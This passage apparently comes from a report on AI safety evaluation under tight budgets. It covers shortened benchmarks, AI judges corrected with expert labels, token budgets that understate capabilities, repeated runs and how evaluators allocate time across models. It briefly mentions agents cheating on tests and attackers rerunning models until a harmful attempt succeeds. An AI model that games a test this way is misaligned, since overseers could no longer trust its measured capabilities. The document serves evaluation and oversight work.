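Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For 100 items that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the standard error is 0.2, which is the difference between a 50% and a 55% chance on a typical item. The sum is correct only if results on different items are independent for a model of a given ability.

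### Shortening question-and-answer benchmarks

The first large savings came from work on HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite that could take more than 4,000 GPU-hours to run on a single model. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) took the published results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios, or groups of tasks. They resampled the scenarios and items at random 1,000 times to see how much the models' ranking changed. The ranking barely moved when they used fewer items per scenario, but it moved a lot when they changed or dropped whole scenarios.

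Flash-HELM, a shortened version of HELM by Perlitz and colleagues, starts with a sample size of 20. It moves up to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all the items only while the model might still rank near the top. On seven new models, it gave nearly the same ranks as the full suite with up to 200 times less computation. It saves the most computation on weak models because it ranks them only roughly. Even the full suite could not reliably identify the best model, and models with adjacent ranks near the top often swapped places when Perlitz and colleagues redrew the items.

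Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, tested models with only 1 to 30 items. Across 87 combinations of model and prompt on six language tasks, they found many pairs of items on which the models' confidence in the right answer rose and fell together. Their algorithm groups such items, picks one "anchor" from each group and weights it by the group's size. The anchors ranked the models more accurately than random items did. Using 30 anchors from a task with 872 items, they predicted a model's answers to the other 842 with 92% agreement. They offer the method as a quick guide during development, not as a replacement for large benchmarks.

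In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied item response theory to MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with about 14,000 questions. They collected results from 395 models and fitted the curves to three quarters of those models, describing each model by several abilities instead of one. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar fitted values and chose the most typical question from each.

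A new model answers only these 100 questions. The evaluator estimates the model's abilities from its answers and uses the fitted curves to predict its chance of answering each of the other questions correctly. The final score combines these predictions with a weighted average of the 100 actual results. This average gets more weight if the curves have predicted other models' results poorly.

For the models left out of the fitting, the estimated accuracy was off by about 2 percentage points on average. When Polo and colleagues chose those models at random, the error was at most 4 points for all but one of them. Most of the 140-fold saving comes from accepting this error. For a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly, an estimate from a random sample of about 380 questions would also be off by 2 points on average. Item response theory therefore needs about a quarter as many questions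 as random sampling.

### Choosing items during the test

A fixed short test still includes items that are too easy or too hard for a particular model. An adaptive test picks each item using the results so far. It starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates the estimate of θ after each answer, and chooses the remaining item that gives the most information at that estimate. It stops when the standard error is small enough.

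Polo and colleagues tried a preliminary adaptive version on MMLU. It reduced the error but took more than five minutes to run. That is slow for 100 multiple-choice questions but would hardly matter for agent tasks that take hours. *BayesAME* (2026), short for Bayesian Active Model Evaluation, is more recent work in this area. Choosing the questions also helps measure calibration. Wang proves that the error then shrinks with the square root of the number of questions instead of the cube root.

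An adaptive test relies heavily on the fitted difficulties. Strong and weak models both pass roughly half of their items, so the raw pass rate does not distinguish them. The evaluator has to report θ, or the score that θ predicts, and both are wrong if the difficulties do not hold for the new model.

### Models unlike the earlier ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. One experiment fitted each method to a random three quarters of the models and predicted the rest. Another fitted each method to the weaker half and predicted the top 30%, which is closer to what an evaluator faces with a new frontier model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

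| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on 50 anchor points | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Item response theory with 50 anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction with correction, 50 random items | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random items | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The regressions predict a model's full score from its score on 50 items, using a relationship fitted to weaker models that does not hold for stronger ones. Item response theory loses its advantage over a random sample but fails less badly than the regressions. Polo and colleagues reported that their method still worked on the newest models in their data, but that was probably an easier test, since a newer model is not always stronger than older ones.

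Only one method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, still beat the average of 50 random items for stronger models. It uses the earlier models' results to predict the new model's result on every item, measures the average error of these predictions on the 50 items the new model has attempted, and subtracts that error from the average prediction. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The gain was modest, and for stronger models 100 random items did better.

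Zhang and colleagues also claim that no method beats a random sample twice as large, even for similar models, but their averages do not support this. The best method had an average error of 2.7 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 points for 100 random items.

Models can differ in which items they get right as well as in strength, and both differences matter. Zhang and colleagues measured how much more often two models succeed and fail on the same items than would be expected from their scores alone. If two models each score 80%, they would agree on 68% of the items by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method except plain random sampling, the error tended to grow as the similarity fell.

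*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing scores in a table of models and 133 benchmarks. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, which helps an evaluator anticipate which ones may fail. The estimate is based on features of the benchmark and the model, and on how much several predictors disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but predictors fitted to the same earlier models can agree and still be wrong about a new kind of model.

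*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) considers cases where few models have attempted a task or where different models have answered different items, including cases where the new model has not attempted the task. Such predictions could help fill in missing results on a leaderboard like HAL. They are weak evidence about safety, because they cannot reveal a new ability or fault that does not show up in the model's other results.

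### Agent tasks and training tasks

Agent benchmarks are much harder to shorten. The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs describes Ndzomga's method, which keeps only tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. By the information formula, a task in this range provides at least 84% as much information as an ideal one. The method cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and preserves the ranking of agents, even with new scaffolds and newer models.

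The saving is smaller partly because agent benchmarks start with few items. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so it can't be cut a hundredfold. Each remaining task still requires a long and expensive run, and there are fewer earlier results for estimating its difficulty, which may also change with the scaffold.

Agents are also inconsistent. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, the Hugging Face article reports that performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had the same 60% chance on every task, it would pass fewer than 2% of them eight times in a row, so it must be reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. Only repeated runs will show which. Eight runs of everything in HAL's first large sweep would cost about $320,000. Even with a 3.5-fold saving, they would cost about $91,000, more than twice as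 much as running the full set once.

The article reports no general way to shorten tests that involve training a model. These benchmarks also have few items, and each item needs its own long run. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, has seven tasks of up to eight hours each. Testing one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each. The datasets range from biological systems to supernova explosions, so a result on one may be weak evidence about performance on another. An evaluator usually can't tell how well a model will perform without training it.

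The available shortcuts narrow what the test measures. PaperBench, in which agents replicate research papers, has a cheaper version that scores the code without running it. This halves the cost of the agent's work to about $4,000 and cuts the cost of grading by 85%, but it does not show whether the replication works. Another approach is to train every model design on a fixed list once and publish the results for others to use. NAS-Bench-101 did this with more than 100 years of processor time, but its results do not cover designs that are not on the list.

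### AI judges with human checks

For tests with free-text answers, scoring can cost more than running the model. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that human labelling is slow and expensive, and that labellers often disagree. Many evaluators therefore use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), judges make systematic errors, and their verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers. Most evaluation pipelines still use those verdicts uncorrected or apply only rough fixes.

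Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that using one model's answers to grade others can produce a misleading ranking. They used Llama-3-70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, to judge ten of the best models of the time, treating its answers as the answer key. The resulting ranking was badly wrong, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. If every question has two possible answers and the tested models get right everything the judge gets right, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse of their true order.

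Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's bias with a small number of expert labels. The judge scores a large random set of N answers. Experts and the judge both score a separate random set of n answers, and the difference between their averages measures the bias:

Estimate = judge's average on the N answers + average of (expert score − judge's score) on the n answers

Suppose the judge labels 92% of 10,000 answers safe. On another 200 answers, it labels 93% safe and the experts label 88% safe. The judge's estimate is 5 points too high on those 200, so we subtract 5 points from 92% to get a corrected estimate of 87%. A refined version of this method multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, so that a poor judge can't make the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone.

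The gain in precision has a limit, however many answers the judge scores. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', adding the judge's scores to n expert labels gives an estimate at most as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) expert labels alone. In the example, suppose the judge passed 14 answers that the experts failed, and failed 4 that they passed. It then agrees with the experts 91% of the time, but ρ² is only about 0.25. With the best weight, the judge's 10,000 extra verdicts make the estimate about as precise as one from 265 expert labels, a gain of only about 65 labels.

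Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score. The judge can then at most double the value of the expert labels. For example, suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts and the judge is wrong about 5% of the answers. At best, all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, so it flags 10% of the answers, half of which are real failures. At worst, all its mistakes are missed failures, so it flags nothing.

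This limit is especially restrictive for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, its safety score is 99.9%. The judge can then save more than half of the expert labels only if it is wrong less than once in 1,000 answers.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest judges scored a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The tested models are from 2024 or earlier, but the proof does not depend on the models used.

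The proof does allow larger savings when judging is easier than the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. This might happen when a judge only has to check a log to see whether an agent deleted a file. *Agent-as-a-Judge* covers judges that run explicit checks before giving a verdict, which could make them more accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead builds the judge's rates of correct and false alarms into the estimate. Information about these rates from earlier tests could reduce the number of expert labels needed, but only if the rates also hold for the new model.

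The limit applies to estimating how often a model fails. A judge can save much more expert time when the goal is to find examples of failure. In the best case above, experts would find about ten failures by reading 20 flagged answers, compared with about one by reading 20 random answers.

### Thresholds and rare events

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a test of dangerous skills. If a model's true score is 40%, about 25 random items will usually show that it is below the threshold. If its true score is 58%, the evaluator needs about 2,300 random items for a margin of error of 2 points at 95% confidence. An average error of 2 points is harmless for the first model, but with the second it leaves the evaluator unable to tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

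The evaluator could copy Flash-HELM by starting with a small sample and adding items only if the score is close to the threshold. The stopping rule has to account for repeated checks of the score, since each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result.

Predicting the score from earlier models is riskier. A model that approaches a danger threshold for the first time is often stronger than the models used to fit the method. The average errors that Zhang and colleagues report do not show whether the predictions were too high or too low. But the type of regression they used pulls predictions towards the scores of the earlier models, so it is more likely to underestimate a stronger model than overestimate it, and underestimating is the more harmful mistake in a test of dangerous skills.

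A shortened test can miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 14 of 14,000 prompts. A short version of the test with an average error of 2 points cannot distinguish the model's 99.9% safety score from a perfect one. A random sample of 100 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including any of the 14.

A carefully selected set of 100 prompts could be even worse than a random one. Prompts that every earlier model answered safely carry almost no information about differences between models, so an efficient selection includes few of them. The fitted curves would also predict safe answers to the omitted prompts. Because the selection is not random, the evaluator cannot use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the failure rate.

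Ndzomga's filter has a similar problem with hard tasks. It removes tasks that earlier agents passed less than 30% of the time, which would include a cyberattack that no agent had yet managed. The first success on such a task could matter more than the rest of the score. An evaluator can still use a shortened test to compare models or track one through training, but should use some of the capacity this frees to run the hardest tasks and a fresh random sample of prompts.

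## Testing with less time and compute per task

An evaluator can also test every item on the list but use less time and compute on each. It might allow one attempt instead of ten, stop the agent after a million tokens, leave out a useful tool, or finish the work in two weeks. The test then looks complete because every item has a result, but some failures may come from the limits rather than from the model.

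Testing with too little time or compute makes a model look safer. In a capability test, an agent that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have needed another attempt or more tokens. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and a result that shows no dangerous capability is less reliable than one that does. In a safeguard test, a tester with too little time finds fewer ways past the filters, so the safeguards look stronger than they are.

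The score is a lower bound only if the successes are real. The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Agents can also cheat, which is why METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How many attempts are enough

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, the same formula as for rare failures.

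| Success rate per attempt | Seen in 1 attempt | In 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

A model that succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time will usually fail all ten attempts in a test and so look harmless. An attacker who can run it 59 times and ignore the failures will probably succeed at least once. The low success rate protects the target only if failed attempts are expensive or raise an alarm.

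The same reasoning gives a rough sensitivity for the invented evaluator, which could study each of its 12 models for five weeks instead of 15. A full study misses a hazard 10% of the time. If each week has the same independent chance of exposing the hazard, a study a third as long misses it 0.1<sup>1/3</sup>, or 46%, of the time, so its sensitivity is about 54%. The true figure would be lower if the staff spent the first weeks connecting tools, and higher if most hazards were easy to find.

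More attempts do not help if every attempt stops too early. If a task takes at least 30 million tokens and each attempt is limited to 10 million, the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) is zero, and 1,000 attempts will all fail.

### What happens at larger token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that larger budgets substantially raised models' success on its private hacking tasks, and that newer models gained more than older ones. AISI then tested this on a wider range of work in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The paper also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which covered some of the same models and several others.

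The test differed from the usual one in three ways. Agents could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks. When an agent's working record passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the agent could continue. Agents could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each of the six models made ten attempts at each of the 398 tasks, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without, for a total of 23,880 attempts.

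The table compares each benchmark's usual published budget with the larger one. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
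| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small because they are measured from the published tests with the highest token limits, which already allow 7.3 million or 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Those published tests capture most of that gain, but an evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens misses it. The average for FrontierMath is imprecise because it rests on 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models.

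In cybersecurity, AISI used 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must break into a system and find hidden text. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks (roughly six) only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. All ten models were still improving at 50 million.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Repeated submissions raised the HealthBench score by about 14 points, but only because McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer in each attempt. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user would benefit only if they had a way to identify the good one.

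Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. An evaluator should therefore give the model the feedback that a real attacker would have. Someone testing an exploit finds out at once whether it works, but someone following instructions for a toxin may not.

Other studies also find that spending more does not always help, so a high cost does not prove that an evaluation elicited a model's abilities well. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with BOTS v1, in which agents investigate security logs. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve it on BOTS v1, where agents often spent the extra money on searches after they had already missed the key clue. The Hugging Face article reports that a setting for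 longer reasoning lowered accuracy in most of the runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On one of the leaderboard's web benchmarks, an agent that cost $171 to run scored 42%, while another that cost $1,577 scored 40%.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the number of tokens a task requires with the time it takes a skilled person. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens by any agent. The number of tokens rose roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that took a person twice as long required 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI estimates that a one-minute task requires thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions.

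These round numbers are only a loose guide. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week of work should take only 40 times as many tokens as an hour of work, whereas going from millions to billions is an increase of about 1,000 times. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and the first successes needed at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At the high end, AISI cites a model that used up to a billion tokens on rebuilding a program, which would have taken an engineer weeks.

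A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers estimates of a model's time horizon, a popular measure of ability. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

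The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. An evaluator who gives every generation the same budget to keep the comparison fair will therefore underestimate the newest models most.

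### Short windows and harder tasks

Using more tokens also takes more time, because each step of a long attempt has to wait for the one before. A short access window often leaves staff no time to work out why an agent failed and try again with better prompts or tools.

In September 2026, METR (2026) used five tasks over 10 business days to test whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Such a label is useful because readers might otherwise mistake a short pre-release test for a full one.

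Public models are easier to access, but staff time still limits testing. METR warns on its measurement tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may lead it to measure a model some time after release or not at all.

The available tasks also limit the measurement. To measure a time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not use them to find where the model's ability ended. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy". More tokens would not have narrowed the interval much, because the test had too few tasks of the right difficulty.

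METR extended its measurements in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from public models and conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

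Both additions use up expert time. To measure the difficulty of a 40-hour task directly, an evaluator has to pay someone for a week, and one person's time is a poor estimate of the average. Estimating the difficulty costs less but adds another source of error. Open-ended tasks also need people to judge the results. In one METR task, models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs, so every extra attempt uses some of their time as well as tokens.

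The researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. But if METR's staff had scored 30 designs, for example, then by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the model's designs could still be useful. Better prompts might also raise the share of useful designs, although AISI's findings suggest that extra compute helps less when a model cannot check its own work.

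### Consistency across repeated runs

A single run is poor evidence of whether a model can ever do something dangerous or of how often it fails. One success in many attempts at a dangerous task may be enough to cause harm, and an evaluator needs to know the failure rate of an agent that handles payments or a monitor that has to catch every attack.

Scores can differ widely depending on how repeated runs are counted. On τ-bench, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. An agent would get roughly these scores if it always passed 25% of the tasks, passed another 70% half the time, and never passed the remaining 5%. It would also pass about 95% of the tasks at least once in eight runs. Other mixtures would fit the τ-bench figures too, but in this one the single-run score greatly overstates the agent's reliability and greatly understates what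 it can do.

Demonstrating high reliability takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at a task at least 95% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 runs without a failure, the same number needed to detect an ability that appears in 5% of runs. According to the Hugging Face article, even eight runs would raise the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench from $9,500 to more than $75,000. By April 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused its evaluations of new models to concentrate on reliability.

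Some of the inconsistency comes from the test, not the agent. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, about 40% of runs had errors in the test environment, such as a tool or website that did not work properly. Staff who read the logs can discard these runs, but must then pay for replacements.

Researchers disagree about whether newer models are more reliable. The Hugging Face article quotes a study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, which found only small improvements in consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark they analysed except HealthBench. They counted a task as within reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, and they allowed large budgets and repeated answers. Their measure is therefore closer to what a model can do with plenty of help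 than to how it performs in ordinary use.

A rule that requires at least two successes in five attempts would be poor at detecting danger. It excludes lucky successes, which makes sense when comparing generations of models. But a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would meet it only 26% of the time, and one with a 5% chance only 2% of the time.

Evaluators can do fewer repeated runs by deciding when to stop as the results come in. AISI recommends that they keep sampling where uncertainty is high and stop once they reach a level of precision chosen in advance. Simpler rules work for the two questions above. An evaluator can stop at the first verified success when testing whether an agent can do a task at all, and at the first failure when testing whether it succeeds eight times out of eight. For the agent in the example, stopping at the first failure takes an average of 3.4 runs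 per task instead of eight.

### How far the remedies go

The most direct remedy is to raise the budget until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in this way. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

Growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log<sub>10</sub>2

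They call the growth weak if it is below one percentage point. One or two successes can decide the outcome of this test. On the capture-the-flag tasks, each model made 355 attempts, so a single new success in the last doubling gives growth of 0.9 points, which counts as weak. Two give 1.9 points, which does not. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts for each model and type of feedback, one late success gives 5.5 points.

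A curve can also flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both stopped improving before the 100-million-token limit. Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps, while Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the end of its ability at a much lower level. An evaluator who sees a flat curve at a low score should try different tools and prompts before concluding that the model lacks the skill. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and say that others might produce larger gains.

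An attempt that used 50 million input tokens would cost $750 at Claude Opus 4.1's price of $15 per million. Five such attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $266,000 for one model, more than six times the cost of the leaderboard's entire first sweep. The actual cost could be much lower, because successful attempts stop early and developers often charge less for text the model has already processed. But the models were still improving at that token budget, so the evaluator would have to spend even more to find where their performance levels off.

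If the evaluator can't test up to the plateau, it can test with as much compute as a particular attacker could afford. A clean result would support a narrower claim, for example that the tested agent probably can't complete the attack for $1,000. This claim soon goes out of date. If the price per token falls by 90%, the same attacker can afford ten times as many tokens, and the evaluator has to test again.

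Evaluators can use less compute by extrapolating from runs with smaller token budgets. If they record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, they can calculate the success rate at every budget up to the limit from one set of runs, then extend that curve to larger budgets. AISI is developing methods for this, and evaluators could test them on existing data by hiding all successes above, say, 2.5 million tokens and trying to predict them.

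Such forecasts are more plausible for the average over many tasks than for one dangerous task, where the curve may stay at zero until the budget is large enough. Forecasts based only on the relation between human time and tokens can also be too high. If tokens were the only obstacle, 20 times the budget should have made the time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks at least 20 times longer, but it became only about seven times longer. A curve fitted to older models, however, will tend to underestimate newer ones that make better use of a large budget.

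An evaluator can add a safety margin by assuming that the model is more capable than the test suggests. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the risk from further development by extrapolating the trend in capabilities six months ahead. If even the extrapolated model would fall short of the danger level, the developer should not reach that level unexpectedly.

Judging by AISI's figures, a margin for weak elicitation might have to exceed six months of progress just to cover the error from a small token budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplied the time horizon by about seven. Six months of progress would multiply it by 2.4 if it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI had estimated for cyber tasks at the smaller budget, or by 4 to 6.6 at the faster pace of the previous year. METR intended its margin to cover future progress, so an evaluator who also wants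 to allow for a rushed test would need to add a second margin.

The easiest remedy is to report the score as a lower bound, along with the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools and the days of access. AISI recommends treating any score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test ends. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a threshold, but not that it falls below one. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 10 hours. A result of "at least 14 hours" shows that the model needs them, but a result of "at least 2 hours" does not show that it can do without them. On AISI's tasks, the same models could produce either result, depending on the token budget.

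## Dividing capacity between models and risks

An evaluator that can't study every model fully has to decide how much work each one gets. It can study a few in depth, spread its staff thinly over all of them, or run a quick screen on every model and then study the ones that look worrying. It also has to divide its time between risks, since testing for biological weapons risks leaves less time to test for hacking.

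### Three ways to spend 60 weeks

The invented evaluator has 60 evaluator-weeks for 12 models, three of which have a hidden hazard. If it picks four models at random for full studies of 15 weeks each, its sample will contain one hazardous model on average. A full study finds the hazard 90% of the time, so the evaluator finds 0.9 hazards on average.

If the evaluator instead gives each model five weeks, it studies all three hazardous models but is more likely to miss what is wrong with them. Suppose a five-week study has a sensitivity of 50%, a little below the earlier estimate of 54% because staff need some of the time to connect their tools. The evaluator then finds 1.5 hazards on average and has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one, compared with about 69% for the four full studies. Studying every model is the better of these two plans as long as a five-week study finds more than 30%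 of hazards.

Now suppose that a one-week automated screen flags 80% of hazardous models. That is far more than a week of ordinary study would catch, because the screen tests only for warning signs, such as a high score on a related benchmark. Some harmless models will also show those signs. Screening all 12 models takes 12 weeks and leaves 48, enough for 3.2 full studies.

The value of the screen depends on how many harmless models it flags. If it flags 10% of them, it flags 2.4 hazardous and 0.9 harmless models on average, or 3.3 in all. The evaluator can study nearly all of these and finds about 2.1 hazards. If the screen flags a third of harmless models, the total rises to 5.4. The evaluator can then study only 59% of the flagged models and finds about 1.3 hazards, fewer than with 12 short studies. The two plans find the same number of hazards when the screen flags roughly 25% of harmless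 models.

| Plan | Hazards found on average | Chance that a model with a clean result is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Full studies of four random models | 0.9 | 3% (25% for the eight unstudied models) |
| Five weeks on each of 12 models | 1.5 | 14% |
| Screen with 10% false flags, then full studies | 2.1 | 7% if the screen did not flag it |
| Screen with 33% false flags, then full studies | 1.3 | 9% if the screen did not flag it |

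These are expected values calculated from invented inputs, as if every year brought the average number of flags. In practice, some years would bring five flags and others one. With the better screen, an evaluator that can't carry work over to a quieter year would find about 1.9 hazards instead of 2.1.

If a screen flags more models than an evaluator can study in full, the evaluator can shorten each study. Dividing 48 weeks among 5.4 flagged models gives about nine weeks each. If sensitivity rises linearly from 50% at five weeks to 90% at 15, a nine-week study finds about 66% of hazards. The evaluator would then find about 1.6 hazards on average, slightly more than with 12 short studies. So even the poor screen is worth running if the evaluator is willing to follow it with less than full-length studies.

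### Neyman allocation and expected harm

The models in this example all look alike before testing, but an evaluator usually knows something about the models and the risks that should change how it divides its time.

Statisticians have a standard answer to a related problem. Suppose an evaluator splits a log of conversations into groups and wants the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate that its budget allows. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, draws more items from groups that are large or variable. An extended version also draws more from groups that are cheap to check:

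n<sub>h</sub> ∝ N<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>h</sub> / √c<sub>h</sub>

Here n<sub>h</sub> is the number of items to draw from group h, N<sub>h</sub> is the size of the group, σ<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation of the results within it, and c<sub>h</sub> is the capacity needed to check one item. Each group adds an amount proportional to N<sub>h</sub>²σ<sub>h</sub>²/n<sub>h</sub> to the variance of the estimate. The formula sets the sample sizes so that a little more capacity would reduce the variance by the same amount whichever group received it.

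Suppose the log holds 90,000 ordinary conversations and 10,000 about biology. About 10% of the ordinary ones contain a minor fault, and a reviewer can check one conversation in a minute. About 0.1% of the biology ones contain dangerous advice, and an expert needs 25 minutes to check each conversation. The standard deviations are 0.3 for the ordinary conversations and about 0.03 for the biology ones. With 1,000 minutes to spend, the formula allocates time for about 945 ordinary conversations and two about biology. This sample gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate, but about a 0.2% chance of seeing any of the ten dangerous answers.

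When one severe failure matters more than thousands of small ones, the evaluator should spend each extra minute where it expects to prevent the most harm, rather than minimise the error of an average. A minute of testing on ordinary conversations finds a fault 10% of the time, and a minute on biology finds a dangerous answer 0.004% of the time. If finding a failure prevents the harm it would have done, biology should come first whenever a dangerous answer is more than 2,500 times as harmful as a minor fault, which working instructions for a pathogen would easily be.

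The same reasoning applies to whole models. Let V be the probability that a model has a hazard, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the chance that someone acts on the finding. Suppose, as before, that every week of study has the same independent chance of exposing a hazard, so that a study of w weeks misses it with probability 0.1<sup>w/15</sup>. If models A and B both get some time, the best plan gives A more than B by:

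15 × log<sub>10</sub>(V<sub>A</sub>/V<sub>B</sub>) weeks

A model with ten times the expected harm of another should therefore get 15 more weeks, the length of a full study. If two of the 12 models each have ten times the expected harm of the others, those two get 17.5 weeks each and the other ten get 2.5 weeks each. If all the models look equally risky, the formula gives each of them five weeks. The formula fails if staff spend the first two weeks connecting tools, because a 2.5-week study is then nearly worthless and it is better to drop some models.

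Nobody can estimate V precisely, and two experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the harm from a cyberattack. Because the allocation depends on the logarithm of V, doubling V shifts only about 4.5 weeks of evaluation time, but a tenfold error shifts enough time for a whole study.

### How evaluators rank the risks

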